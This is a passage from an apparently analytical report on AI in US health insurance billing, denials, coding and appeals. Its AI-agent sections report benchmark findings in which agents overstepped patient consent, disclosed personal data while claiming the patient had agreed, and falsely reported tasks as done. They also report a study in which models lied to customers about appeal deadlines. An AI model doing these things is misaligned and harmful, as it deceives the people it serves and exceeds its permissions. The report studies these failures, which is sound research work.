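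Hospital audits should also become cheaper, and Medicare could check more than the 4 percent of admissions it audited at the programme's peak. It should not expect to save $24 for each additional dollar it spends on audits, because auditors presumably started with the most doubtful stays. In Shi's study, hospitals that already had software to check medical necessity used it to admit fewer borderline patients. A language model that writes a persuasive justification for every admission could instead let a hospital pass its audits without changing whom it admits.

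Shi's result also doesn't carry over easily to disputes about severity codes. The auditors she studied asked whether the patient needed to be admitted. An insurer that removes a complication code after the patient has gone home pays less without reducing the care provided, as in the second row of the table above.

Doctors resubmitted only 34 percent of denied Medicaid claims, compared with about 60 percent for other insurance. If resubmission were cheaper, doctors would collect more from Medicaid and might accept more Medicaid patients. But they would not necessarily spend less on resubmission. For every 100 denials, 34 resubmissions at $14 each cost $476. If the price fell to $5 and doctors resubmitted all 100, they would spend $500, and insurers would have almost three times as many resubmissions to process. Dunn and colleagues hold insurers' behaviour fixed, so their model can't predict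 whether insurers would respond by denying more claims.

### What insurers expect in 2027

Most current figures are forecasts, and most come from people with money at stake. *Five forces. Few brakes. What 2027 means for healthcare costs*, a June 2026 report by the consulting firm PwC, projects that the cost of treating people will grow in 2027 by 9.0 percent in employer plans and 8.5 percent in plans that people buy themselves. PwC surveyed and interviewed actuaries at 27 insurers, which together cover more than 110 million people in these markets. Both projections equal PwC's revised figures for 2026, so it expects growth to stay high but not speed up.

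AI billing comes first in PwC's list of five causes, and about a fifth of the insurers surveyed named it the most important. But PwC ordered the list by how far each cause is likely to push costs above their historical trend, not by its share of the 9 percent increase. Kim (2026) reports in *AI was supposed to cut health care costs* that one of PwC's authors said labour and supplies still account for more of the increase.

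PwC's chapter on AI billing gives no estimate of how many of the nine percentage points AI billing causes. The chapter also relies on the UCSF study of scribes and the Blue Cross analysis of hospital stays, so it should not count as separate confirmation of either. It mainly adds the insurers' own expectations.

On a plan that costs $10,000 per member, 9 percent is $900. The latest Blue Cross estimate for hospital coding comes to less than $5 per person a year. Coding of office visits and other outpatient care would add to that, but would have to add a great deal to account for much of the $900.

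Insurers use projections like these to set premiums. If the projections overestimate how much AI billing will raise costs, members and employers will pay for some of the difference in their 2027 premiums.

Tim Noel, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, expects the pressure on costs to fade. He told reporters in June that AI billing tools had clearly raised the cost per visit, but that this would "get to saturation", according to Becker's *UnitedHealthcare CEO*. This is somewhat plausible because the billing levels for visits and the severity levels for hospital stays both have a maximum.

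But saturation would end the growth without reversing it. If coding AI raises costs by 1 percent a year for three years and then finds no more codes to add, costs remain about 3 percent higher. Saturation may also take a long time. In Medicare Advantage, the coding difference was still growing in 2023, 13 years after Medicare began to correct for it. Noel's company, UnitedHealth, also has an interest in both sides, since its best-selling AI product is a coding and billing platform that more than 100 hospital systems use.

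### The savings that companies predict

Roy and S K collected several forecasts of what AI will save:

| Forecast by | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Its own savings in 2026 | Nearly $1 billion |
| HCA | Its own cost savings in 2026 | About $400 million |
| Humana | Its own savings over a few years | More than $100 million |
| McKinsey | Possible savings for insurers, per $10 billion of revenue | $970 million |
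| Morgan Stanley | Possible savings in hospital care by 2050 | Up to $900 billion |

McKinsey's estimate is far higher than the insurers' own. UnitedHealth's insurance business takes in roughly $300 billion a year, so McKinsey's ratio would imply savings of about $29 billion, compared with the $1 billion UnitedHealth expects. The comparison is rough, because McKinsey describes what might be possible and includes savings from guiding patients' care. UnitedHealth also hopes to invest more in AI this year than it expects to save, though some of that spending should pay off later.

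HCA frees real resources if it needs fewer people to process its bills, but if its software brings in $100 million more from insurers, the insurers lose the same amount. HCA uses AI both for doctors' paperwork and for managing its revenue, and the forecasts don't separate labour savings from gains at someone else's expense. The two sides' forecasts therefore can't be added up to get a saving for the country.

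The bank UBS expects insurers' administrative savings to be "competed away over time" because all insurers are pursuing the same efficiencies, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). Members could benefit if insurers compete by lowering premiums, but UBS expects insurers to reinvest the gains in other ways.

Paul Markovich, who runs the parent company of Blue Shield of California, told Axios that AI would eventually remove a lot of administrative cost. Bob Kocher, a partner at the venture capital firm Venrock, thinks it will make health spending grow faster, since the system already rewards providers for more services and more codes. Both predictions could be right, because administration could get cheaper while payments for care rise.

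### The missing total

No study has yet measured the net effect of automation by both providers and insurers on total cost. The Peterson Health Technology Institute has come closest to an overall assessment, concluding that AI may make prior authorization cheaper for individual organizations but has not reduced costs across the system. It also thinks that providers' AI is inflating medical spending, and that the effect of insurers' downcoding is "not yet known". These are informed opinions from its workshop, where nobody had measured the total cost.

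Automation could raise insurers' bills and still reduce the resources the country spends on billing. The American Hospital Association's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) puts administrative spending at more than $1 trillion a year. Saving 1 percent of that would free $10 billion worth of work, about ten times what the Blue Cross companies attribute to more complex hospital coding over two years. The Blue Cross figure covers only those companies' members and is mostly a transfer of money, so one can't simply subtract it from the $10 billion.

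The studies of AI scribes can't show whether this is happening, because they measure what doctors bill but not what insurers spend in response. Shi's study of the hospital audits measured both sides' costs and checked for harm to patients, but it covers a programme that began expanding in 2011, when the software was a tool for checking whether a patient needed to be admitted.

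## What happens to patients?

Insurers' restrictions can delay patients' treatment, end it early or leave them with the bill, and careless coding can add false diagnoses to their medical records. Several good studies measure how insurers' limits on care affect health, but none separates the effect of an algorithm from that of the coverage rule it applies.

### Waiting for approval

Some of the best evidence of harm from prior authorization concerns buprenorphine-naloxone, a drug for opioid addiction. *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions* estimates that removing the requirement from a Medicare drug plan cut hospital admissions by about 24 percent and emergency visits by 36 percent. Other health spending fell by almost $10 for each extra dollar spent on drugs. A company that covers only drugs would still save money by keeping the requirement,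 because Medicare would pay for the other care.

The estimate combines the rule's effect on prescriptions with the link between prescriptions and hospital use. People who fill their prescriptions may be doing better anyway, so the estimate may exaggerate the benefit. Its range is also wide, from 0.3 to 12.1 fewer admissions per plan a year. For drugs in general, Brot and colleagues could not tell whether prior authorization harms health.

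The evidence on cancer treatment is weaker. *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center* reports that insurers eventually approved, without changes, almost two-thirds of the radiotherapy plans they had denied at one large cancer centre. In 60 of the denied cases, the treatment was meant to cure. Over a median follow-up of 18 months, the cancer recurred or grew at the treated site in six of these cases, and five of the patients died. The study didn't compare them with similar patients whose insurers had approved at once, so it can't show whether the denials made a difference.

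*The Patient Experience of Prior Authorization for Cancer Care* (Chino, Baez and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 178 patients who had been through prior authorization. Most of the delays they reported lasted two weeks or more, and 22 percent did not get the care their doctors had recommended. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

Doctors report harm far more often than the outcome studies can confirm. In the American Medical Association's *AMA survey*, 26 percent of physicians said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospital stay, permanent damage or death, and 79 percent said that patients abandon treatment because of it. The survey covered 1,000 physicians in December 2025, according to *Denials, delays and burdens keep growing* in Becker's ASC Review. In a separate survey of 730 radiation oncologists, cited in *Patient Perspectives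 on Prior Authorization for Cancer Care*, 30 percent blamed prior authorization for adverse events.

These are percentages of doctors, not of patients, so they don't measure how often patients are harmed. If each of the 1,000 doctors had made 1,000 requests and 260 of the doctors had each seen one patient seriously harmed, the rate would be 260 per million requests. If those 260 had each seen 20 such patients, the rate would be 20 times higher, but the survey result would be the same. The association also campaigns against prior authorization, though its members do see what happens to patients.

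Faster approval would benefit patients. In *Factors Associated With Patients Not Receiving Oral Anticancer Drugs*, 70 percent of the 1,197 new prescriptions for cancer pills required prior authorization. Insurers such as Blue Shield of California say that AI can give near-instant decisions, according to the North Carolina Medical Society's *Physicians say prior authorization stands in the way of medically necessary care*. But software that approves only the obvious cases leaves patients with complicated cases waiting, unless it frees enough staff to review their requests sooner. Insurers could show whether AI gets patients treated sooner by publishing how long they wait for treatment, including those whose requests go to a human reviewer.

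### Shorter stays in nursing facilities

The main complaint about nH Predict is that its use leads to people being sent home from nursing facilities too early. Rajeev Kumar, who represents long-term care doctors, says naviHealth's calculations can conflict with what medical teams recommend, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Advantage plans may shorten nursing home stays*. On average, though, Medicare Advantage members seem to do about as well after shorter stays.

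The largest study is *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025). Members of Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare differ to begin with, so the researchers looked for people in Medicare Advantage in 2021 who would probably have been in traditional Medicare in 2015, before private plans grew so much. They compared how outcomes changed between 2015 and 2021 for patients like these and for patients like those who stayed in traditional Medicare.

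Nursing facility stays became about nine days shorter in traditional Medicare, where there is no private insurer to end them, and shortened by 6.3 days more than that in Medicare Advantage. In the 100 days after leaving the hospital, Medicare Advantage members were slightly less likely to die (by 0.3 percentage points) or to return to a hospital (by 1.5 points). Among patients who went to nursing facilities, members were 2.7 points more likely to become more independent in tasks such as dressing and bathing. Many of the lost days may therefore have been unnecessary.

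If 100 patients each lose a week of care and only five of them needed it, the average outcome may look fine even if those five are seriously harmed. Roy and colleagues also excluded anyone who had been in a hospital or nursing facility, or had received home health care, in the previous 100 days. These patients are often frail and are probably the most likely to need a much longer stay than an algorithm predicts.

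Coding could also make Medicare Advantage look better than it is. The researchers matched patients partly by recorded diagnoses. If private plans record more diagnoses for the same state of health, a Medicare Advantage patient is healthier than a match with the same recorded diagnoses. Comparing changes over time removes this bias only if the coding difference stays constant, and MedPAC found that it grew after 2016. The bias may be small, because many of the diagnoses came from hospitals rather than insurers' chart reviews.

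Smaller studies are less reassuring. *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes* (Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2024) compared about 285,000 patients who received care at home. Those in Medicare Advantage had fewer visits and were less likely to improve in self-care and mobility, though more likely to remain in the community afterwards. Roy and colleagues found the opposite for improvement at home. Their design accounts better for differences between the two groups, and one of the organizations behind the Prusynski study is a home health company, which sells these visits. A Vanderbilt University survey of nearly 2,400 patients, described by McKnight's, also found that Medicare Advantage members reported less improvement.

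### Stroke and hip fracture

The results are worse for patients who may need a rehabilitation hospital, which offers more intensive therapy than a nursing facility. *Association of Medicare Advantage Enrollment With Post‐Acute Care Use* covers about 274,000 hospital stays for stroke or hip fracture in counties where Medicare Advantage grew quickly between 2012 and 2017. Medicare Advantage members went to rehabilitation hospitals less often, and more of them died.

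A second study helps to check whether the missing rehabilitation could explain those deaths. *Comparative Effectiveness of Inpatient Rehabilitation Versus Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2025) examined 55 hospitals that closed their rehabilitation units. Patients treated after a closure often went to nursing facilities instead, for reasons that had little to do with their own health or insurer. Multiplying the two studies' results gives a rough prediction of the extra deaths under Medicare Advantage:

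| | Stroke | Hip fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer members sent to rehabilitation hospitals | 8.9 points | 14.4 points |
| Extra deaths within 90 days among patients sent to nursing facilities instead | 6.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Predicted extra deaths among all members | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Extra deaths found among all members | 0.6 points (30 days) | 1.3 points (90 days) |

The prediction is close enough to make the explanation believable, even though it assumes that everyone who missed a rehabilitation hospital went to a nursing facility, when some went home. The increase in deaths was also larger where rehabilitation hospitals had been used most, at 2.0 points for stroke and 2.3 for hip fracture after 90 days. But the margins of error are wide, and the overall increase for stroke could be almost zero.

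Another study reached a different result. After Ohio stopped requiring its retirees to use a Medicare Advantage plan, those in traditional Medicare went to rehabilitation hospitals more often but were no less likely to die or return to a hospital within 30 days, according to Healthcare Dive. Thirty days may be too short to see the whole effect.

Less care may suit some patients near the end of life. *Medicare-Covered Services Near the End of Life* reports that in their last six months, Medicare Advantage members were 5.2 percentage points less likely to go from a hospital to a rehabilitation or nursing facility. They were more likely to go home, with hospice care or no care at all. Since the study included only people who died, it can't show whether more treatment would have kept others alive.

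The stroke and hip fracture data end in 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so that tool can't explain the company's share of the extra deaths. To study the tool itself, researchers could compare patients admitted just before and just after an insurer updated its forecasting model. The two groups would face the same coverage rules but receive different forecasts. Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2019) also used a sudden change, the rise in patients' daily charges after day 20, to study shorter stays in *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities*.

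### Extra days in the hospital

Medicare Advantage members may spend less time in nursing facilities partly because they wait longer in hospitals first. The research organization NORC found that they stayed in the hospital two to nine days longer than traditional Medicare patients before moving to further care, LeadingAge reports. NORC did not test whether prior authorization caused the delay, and a coalition that includes hospital associations funded the analysis, according to Becker's Payer Issues. A more careful study described by AJMC also found that members were more likely to have extended hospital stays.

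Roy and colleagues counted only from the day patients left the hospital. A patient who waits five days in a hospital bed for approval may then need fewer days in a nursing facility, which would look like a saving in their data.

### Bills after a denial

The harm from a denial can depend on whether the patient can pay for care while she appeals. Suppose she needs 30 days in a nursing facility that charges $400 a day, and her insurer stops paying after day 17. If she stays, she owes $5,200 for the other 13 days, which she can get back if she wins an appeal. If she can't find the money, she may have to go home, and winning an appeal months later will not give her the missed therapy.

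Some billing disputes never reach patients, because insurers' contracts often forbid in-network providers from charging them for claims the insurer refuses. Downcoding can save patients money if they pay a percentage of the price.

### Diagnoses that patients do not have

A false code may also remain in a patient's records after the bill is settled. If the anaemia cases that one Blue Cross insurer audited were typical of that hospital system, about 19 of every 100 new mothers there had an unsupported diagnosis.

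The risk to a patient from a false diagnosis depends on where it is recorded. If it appears only in an insurer's submission to Medicare, her doctors may never see it. If it is in her medical record, it can mislead a doctor who is choosing a drug or looking for the cause of new symptoms. A life insurer that asks for her records may also charge her more or refuse to cover her. Past anaemia would probably have little effect on the doctor's or life insurer's decisions, but a false diagnosis of heart failure could affect them a lot.

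AI scribes could make such errors last longer. Because the Abridge scribe draws on diagnoses already on file and doctors change little of its text, a false diagnosis could appear in note after note until it looks well established. The risk is plausible, but no study seems to have followed patients with false codes to see how often they come to harm.

Recording a real illness can help a patient if someone then treats it. A prompt about low haemoglobin, for example, might remind a doctor to prescribe iron. But much of the extra coding in Medicare Advantage was for conditions with no sign of treatment, so patients have probably benefited much less than one would expect from the growth in diagnoses. Scribes may help patients more directly, since doctors who use them report less exhaustion and see slightly more people.

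### Appeals written by AI

Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance offer patients AI tools for writing appeals. With this type of service, the patient supplies the denial letter and medical documents, and the software drafts an appeal for her to send. The law professor Jennifer Oliva, interviewed by Rogin, Mufson and Immell in *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, put the usual fee at $40 or $50. Oliva said the tools seemed to have worked well in reported cases, but people who win are more likely to tell their story. There seems to be no independent study of either company's success rate.

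The success rate of appeals would be a poor measure of how much an AI tool helps patients, because most appeals succeed without AI. Suppose a tool doubles the number of Medicare Advantage appeals from 115 to 230 per 1,000 denials, and half of the additional appeals succeed. The success rate falls from 81 to about 65 percent, but about 57 more patients get care.

Besides writing an appeal letter, a human advocate finds out which company is responsible, gets documents from clinics and keeps calling until someone acts. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work in 47 simulations based on real patients' cases. In one, an agent has to obtain a mobility scooter through Ohio Medicaid.

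Claude Opus 5, the agent that got the best results, achieved everything the patient needed in 81.6 percent of its attempts. But it did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5 percent, and no model did better than 29 percent on the hard cases. Most of the permission failures across all 14 models involved the patient's consent. In the scooter case, Claude Opus 5 had permission to contact only the primary care office, but it gave a wheelchair clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number and said he had agreed.

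A company could avoid some of these failures by asking patients for broader consent at the start. An agent's false report of success may be more dangerous, because a patient who thinks her appeal has been filed may miss the deadline. When agents clearly reported finishing, they had left required work undone 32 percent of the time.

Vasudevan and colleagues did not test human advocates, so it is unclear how much worse the agents are. The agents' main difficulty was working out what to do. When the researchers gave two models a list of steps that would work, one model's rate of success without breaking rules rose from 30 to 92 percent, and the other's rose from 44 to 97 percent. Claude Opus 5 cost about $5 per case, and some other models cost much less, so an agent that follows an expert's plan could be useful well before it can replace the expert.

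### A false deadline

Patients may also have to deal with an insurer's AI agent. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment from August in which 18 models played customer service agents in eight fields, including health insurance. The researchers first checked that each model knew what the customer was owed. In one conversation, a customer asked how to appeal a denied MRI claim, and Claude Sonnet 5 falsely replied that the appeal deadline had passed.

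In this part of the experiment, the researchers told the models to refuse what the customer was owed, invent a believable reason and keep the customer's trust, and gave examples of how to do it. Claude Sonnet 5 lied in 36 to 38 percent of conversations under these instructions. When given only a business reason to refuse, it lied in 1.6 percent, about as often as with no such reason.

Some other models lied with less prompting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of conversations when it had only the business reason, while GPT-5.5 never lied in either setting. But even the milder prompt was fairly strong. Its version for shop refunds told the agent to avoid paying "by any means available to you in the conversation".

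The lies' success depended largely on how trusting the customer was. The customer was another AI model with access to the real policy. Among the 11 models that lied most, distrustful customers caught 72 percent of the lies told for business reasons, compared with 32 percent for trusting customers. Real patients may behave differently, and a patient who has lost her denial letter may have no easy way to check a deadline. There is no sign that an insurer has given an agent such instructions.

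### Who is least able to appeal

Patients in households earning less than $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial, according to a 2025 study by Horný, Yu and Hoagland, cited by Vasudevan and colleagues. They also have less money to pay for care during an appeal. Illness is another obstacle, since someone in intensive care can't easily gather documents and may die before the appeal ends.

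A determined doctor can make up for some of this, but only 31 percent of doctors in the American Medical Association's survey said they always appeal an adverse decision. Two patients with the same illness and insurer may get different care because only one of their doctors appeals.

Oliva worries that insurers could use AI to identify expensive patients who are unlikely to appeal or to live until an appeal is decided. UnitedHealthcare staff discussed predicting appeals, though their stated purpose was more benign.

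AI appeal tools could narrow the gap because they cost far less than a lawyer. But they could widen it if most of the people who use them would have appealed anyway. To use one, a patient has to know that she can appeal, find the tool and have her records ready. A clinic that drafted an appeal for every patient whose claim was denied, and asked only for her consent, would reach people who would never have looked for help.

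## Where does the contest settle?

If clinics used software to appeal every denial, insurers would probably respond with software of their own. It is too early to observe where such exchanges end, but game theory, simulations and the history of Medicare Advantage give some idea. Two standard models make nearly opposite predictions. The first is a contest over a disputed sum, in which better tools on both sides cancel out and cheaper tools make smaller disputes worth pursuing. The second is an inspection game, in which cheap checking nearly eliminates upcoding.

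### A contest over a disputed sum

A hospital and an insurer disagree about D dollars. The hospital spends x on its case and the insurer spends y. In what economists call a Tullock contest, the hospital's expected share of the money is

ax ÷ (ax + by)

where a and b measure how much each side's software gets out of a dollar of effort.

Each side keeps spending until its last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. For the hospital, the last dollar is worth D × aby ÷ (ax + by)², and for the insurer it is worth D × abx ÷ (ax + by)². Both must equal 1, so x and y are equal. Putting x in place of y gives

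x = y = D × ab ÷ (a + b)²

If the two sides have equally good tools, each spends a quarter of D, so together they spend half of the disputed money on the dispute. If both sides double the quality of their tools, ab and (a + b)² both grow fourfold, and neither the spending nor the shares change.

A one-sided improvement does change the result. In a $1,000 dispute where the better tool is twice as good:

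| Who has the better tool | Each side spends | Hospital's share | Hospital keeps, after costs | Insurer pays, with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | $250 | 1/2 | $250 | $750 |
| Hospital only | $222 | 2/3 | $444 | $889 |
| Insurer only | $222 | 1/3 | $111 | $556 |

The hospital gains $194 by getting the tool first, or $139 by catching up with an insurer that already has it. The insurer gains the same amounts. If the tool costs less than $139 per dispute, each side should buy it whatever the other does. Both then end up back in the table's first row, less the price of the tool. This can happen without either side reacting to the other, which fits the evidence that hospitals and insurers mostly adopted AI for their own reasons.

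Each side also pays a fixed cost, F, to open a file and find the records, however small the claim. With equal tools, fighting leaves each side D/4 better off than giving up, before subtracting F. So a claim is worth contesting only if D is more than 4F, unless the other side is unlikely to respond.

*AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) puts a medical practice's average cost of reworking a denied claim at $25. If that cost were entirely fixed and the insurer's were the same, the threshold would be $100. Software that cut each side's fixed cost to $2 would lower the threshold to $8.

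Cigna's cut from a level 4 to a level 3 visit, worth about $41 at Medicare's prices, falls between those two thresholds. If a dispute costs $25 to start, a doctor who expects Cigna to contest it does better to accept the cut. If it costs $2 to start, the doctor and Cigna each spend about $12 in total, and the doctor comes out $8.25 ahead on average. Together they spend $24.50 on a dispute that would not have happened when starting one cost $25.

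Each side saves $23 on every large dispute, but two new $41 disputes are enough to use up the combined saving of $46. Total spending therefore depends on how many small claims fall below the old threshold, and American billing produces a great many of them.

Court data provide an outside check on this prediction. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that the number of people representing themselves in federal civil cases has risen sharply since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The increase is especially large in several types of case that require a lot of drafting, as one would expect if AI made going to court cheaper. But some of these people may have used AI in place of a lawyer, rather than to bring a case they would otherwise have dropped.

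The prediction that half the money is spent on the contest is less reliable. In Medicare's hospital audits, the two sides together spent only about $210 to $260 for every $1,000 saved. The prediction also depends on the formula used to model the contest. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models many contestants competing for a limited number of prizes, where luck adds to effort and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. In that model, contestants spend a larger share of the prizes' value when the prizes are larger or when effort becomes cheaper for everyone. In the Tullock contest, making effort cheaper for everyone doesn't change the share.

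### An inspection game

In the contest model, the hospital's share depends on effort and software, not on whether the patient was really ill. An inspection game lets the insurer find out whether the patient was ill.

The hospital can add a false code worth G dollars to a claim. The insurer can audit the claim at a cost of c, and the audit always reveals whether the claim contains a false code. If it does, the insurer keeps the G dollars and collects a penalty P from the hospital.

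If the insurer never audited, the hospital would always upcode. If it always audited, the hospital would never upcode and the audits would be a waste of money. The game settles where neither side can gain by changing what it does. When the insurer audits a share q of claims, a false code earns the hospital (1 − q)G − qP on average. This is zero when

q = G ÷ (G + P)

When the hospital upcodes a share u of claims, an audit earns the insurer u(G + P) − c on average. This is zero when

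u = c ÷ (G + P)

With a gain and a penalty of $100 each:

| Cost of an audit | Claims audited | Claims upcoded | Audit spending per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | 25% | $25.00 |
| $5 | 50% | 2.5% | $2.50 |

Cheaper audits do not lead to more audits here. The insurer would like to audit more, but the hospital anticipates this and upcodes less, until audits are again barely worth their cost.

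Penalties matter as much as audit costs. If the $100 penalty went to the government instead of the insurer, the insurer would have less reason to audit, and upcoding would be twice as common. With no penalty, the hospital would lose nothing by upcoding, so the insurer would have to audit every claim. Private insurers are often close to this situation, because they usually just pay the lower price when they downcode a claim.

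Real audits also miss some violations, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out a version of the game that allows for this. If audits catch 80 percent of false codes, the insurer in the example has to check 62.5 percent of claims instead of 50 percent. If they catch fewer than half, even auditing every claim will not deter the hospital. An AI scribe could lower the detection rate by writing a fuller and more convincing note for a weak diagnosis.

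### Announcing the audits in advance

The insurer in the inspection game cannot make a binding promise. If it could commit to auditing slightly more than half of all claims, the hospital would stop upcoding. But the insurer would then be paying for audits that never found anything, and would be tempted to stop auditing.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study auditors who can commit to an audit policy. They prove that cheaper audits or higher penalties never leave the auditor, or everyone taken together, worse off. Higher penalties help because if the penalty doubles, the auditor can deter people just as well with half as many audits, which cost less.

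An auditor with too small a budget may deter nobody, however. In their model, everyone claiming the top category is a stable outcome if the share of people the auditor can check is below

(top payment − next payment) ÷ penalty

The three payments for pneumonia were about $4,400, $5,600 and $9,200, so a hospital that exaggerated a stay from the second level to the third would gain about $3,600. If a hospital caught doing this lost the whole $9,200, the insurer would have to be able to audit at least 39 percent of stays to deter it ($3,600 ÷ $9,200). If the penalty were three times the payment, 13 percent would be enough.

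Medicare's audit firms never checked more than about 4 percent of hospital admissions, and they mostly looked for unnecessary stays rather than false codes. Yet many hospitals still bill pneumonia at the lower levels, presumably because they have scruples and fear prosecution. The model leaves out scruples and probably understates the fear of prosecution.

Mougeot and Naegelen (2018) find that Medicare could not avoid the need for audits by designing better prices. If severely ill patients are to receive more intensive treatment than others, no payment scheme without audits can guarantee that providers won't upcode.

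Purchasers of care also have goals besides a low rate of upcoding. *Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2008) compares a purchaser of hospital care that can commit to an audit policy with one that can't. In one version of the model, the purchaser that can't commit audits more and pays higher prices. It gets less upcoding but also lower-quality care, and is worse off overall.

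### Why the models disagree

In the contest, effort only moves money from one side to the other, so equal improvements by both sides cancel out. The inspection game differs because the insurer's effort uncovers facts, such as a blood test result, that a better-written appeal cannot change.

Real disputes lie somewhere between the two. The contest formula can represent this if a and b stand for the strength of each side's evidence instead of its software. If laboratory results make the hospital's case nine times as persuasive as the insurer's, the hospital expects 90 percent of a $1,000 claim, and the two sides spend $180 in total instead of $500. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) reached a similar conclusion about lawsuits, finding that the fairness and cost of the outcome depend on how much effort affects it compared with the true fault.

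The effect of AI therefore depends on whether it helps reviewers find the evidence, for example by pulling every haemoglobin result from the chart, or helps both sides argue, for example by writing a persuasive letter for any diagnosis. Evidence should settle a dispute about anaemia fairly easily once both sides agree on a threshold. Whether an office visit was level 3 or level 4 is more a matter of judgment, so I expect those disputes to be more like the contest.

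*Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI* (2026) makes a related distinction for a different problem, in which parts of a health system hide their spare capacity from each other. AI that only saves effort leaves the reason for hiding capacity in place, and AI that makes the capacity visible often adds consequences for the people who reveal it. Only tools that make cooperating less risky change people's incentives.

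One could test the two models by following an insurer that suddenly gets much cheaper review software. Independent doctors would check random samples of claims from before and after. If the inspection model is right, the share of false codes should fall sharply while the audit rate stays about the same. If the contest model is right, the number of small disputes should rise and the codes should be no more accurate than before.

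### Who inspects the insurer?

So far we have assumed that the insurer is honest. When it wrongly denies a claim, the roles are reversed, and the patient or doctor has to inspect the insurer's decision by filing an appeal.

An insurer that loses an appeal usually just pays what it already owed, so its penalty is close to zero. With a penalty that low, the inspection model implies that patients would have to appeal every denial to deter wrongful ones. They appealed only 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. To make wrongly denying a $1,000 claim unprofitable at that rate, the insurer would have to pay a penalty of about $7,700 on top of the claim each time it lost.

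This calculation assumes that patients are no more likely to appeal wrongful denials than other denials. If they appealed 30 percent of the wrongful ones, a penalty of about $2,300 would be enough.

The cost of handling an appeal acts as a small penalty on insurers for wrongful downcoding. If an insurer spends $40 to process an appeal over a $41 downcoding, wrongful cuts become unprofitable once doctors appeal about half of them. If software reduces that cost to $4, doctors would have to appeal about 91 percent. Software that makes appeals cheaper for insurers to process therefore weakens the deterrent created by making appeals cheaper for doctors to file.

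*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), warns that AI without safeguards could reinforce insurers' existing incentives to delay or deny care. Delay is a particular weakness of appeals as a form of inspection, because the insurer keeps the money while an appeal is pending.

### Most denials are not about catching cheats

*Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions* (League, Shepard and Wagner, 2026) builds an inspection model of health claims and compares it with insurance records from Massachusetts. In the model, a doctor can give an expensive treatment to a patient who needs only a cheap one. If the expensive treatment pays $1,000 and brings $100 more profit than the cheap one, and an audit costs $50, the insurer should audit 10 percent of claims for the expensive treatment. About 5 percent of all claims for it would be for unnecessary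 treatment, so the insurer would deny only 0.5 percent of them.

The model also implies that insurers should never audit claims for cheap care, and that doctors should never bill for something the insurer does not cover.

In the records for 2013 to 2020, however, insurers denied about 14 percent of individual charges, and 26 percent in Medicare Advantage. They denied the cheapest twentieth of services about five times as often as the most expensive twentieth. About 28 percent of the denials were for services that the same insurer denied more than 80 percent of the time, so the provider could have expected the denial.

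League and colleagues think the main reason is that so many insurers have different rules. For example, some almost always refuse to pay separately for drawing blood, while others almost always pay. A clinic that finds it too expensive to learn every insurer's rules sends them all the same kind of bill and accepts some denials. When patients switched insurers, their denial rate rose by about 5 percentage points, often because the clinic had billed the old insurer by mistake.

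If this is right, many denials come from misunderstandings that cost both sides money, and AI that knows each insurer's rules could remove them. This seems to me the most hopeful possibility in this literature. The records end before the new tools arrived, so this is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by checking whether predictable denials of cheap services fall at the clinics that adopt such tools.

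### Gains that fade

Dai and colleagues predict that the extra revenue from AI scribes will not last. Early adopters can gain a good deal. Riverside Health in Virginia, for example, reported 11 percent more billed work with the Abridge scribe and 14 percent more diagnoses that raise risk scores. But as more providers adopt scribes, insurers tighten their audits, downcode more visits or negotiate lower prices. Providers that adopt late miss the temporary gain and still get the lower prices.

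Take ten clinics that each bill an insurer $100. Five of them buy scribes and bill 10 percent more, so the total rises to $1,050. The insurer then cuts all its prices by 4.8 percent to get back to $1,000:

| | Clinics with scribes | Clinics without |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone adopts | – | $100.00 |
| Five adopt, prices unchanged | $110.00 | $100.00 |
| Five adopt, insurer cuts prices | $104.80 | $95.20 |
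| All ten adopt, insurer cuts prices | $100.00 | – |

Once the contest settles, every clinic earns what it did before, minus the cost of the scribe. Dai and colleagues worry most about small practices and clinics that serve poor patients, because they may be the slowest to adopt one.

The brief by Dai and colleagues contains no data or formal model of this process, but Medicare Advantage offers a partial test. The prediction about losers came true there, since the uniform 5.9 percent cut left insurers that coded lightly worse off. The prediction that gains fade has held up less well. Dai and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the formulas quickly, but plans' gains outgrew the early corrections until the stricter V28 model arrived.

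Private insurers may act faster because they are spending their own money. But a large hospital system that an insurer can't do without may be able to refuse a price cut. Its gains could then last while smaller practices pay for them. To check this, researchers could test whether clinics without a scribe negotiate lower prices with insurers in areas where most of their competitors have one than in areas where few do.

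### Pressure that moves elsewhere

The inspection model gives the hospital only one way to cheat. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Medi-Sim, a simulated hospital with several ways to cheat. An administrator sets the rules, and teams of clinicians respond. The teams can exaggerate codes, choose easier patients, make patients wait, change how much effort they put into treatment, and decide who gets scarce resources such as beds.

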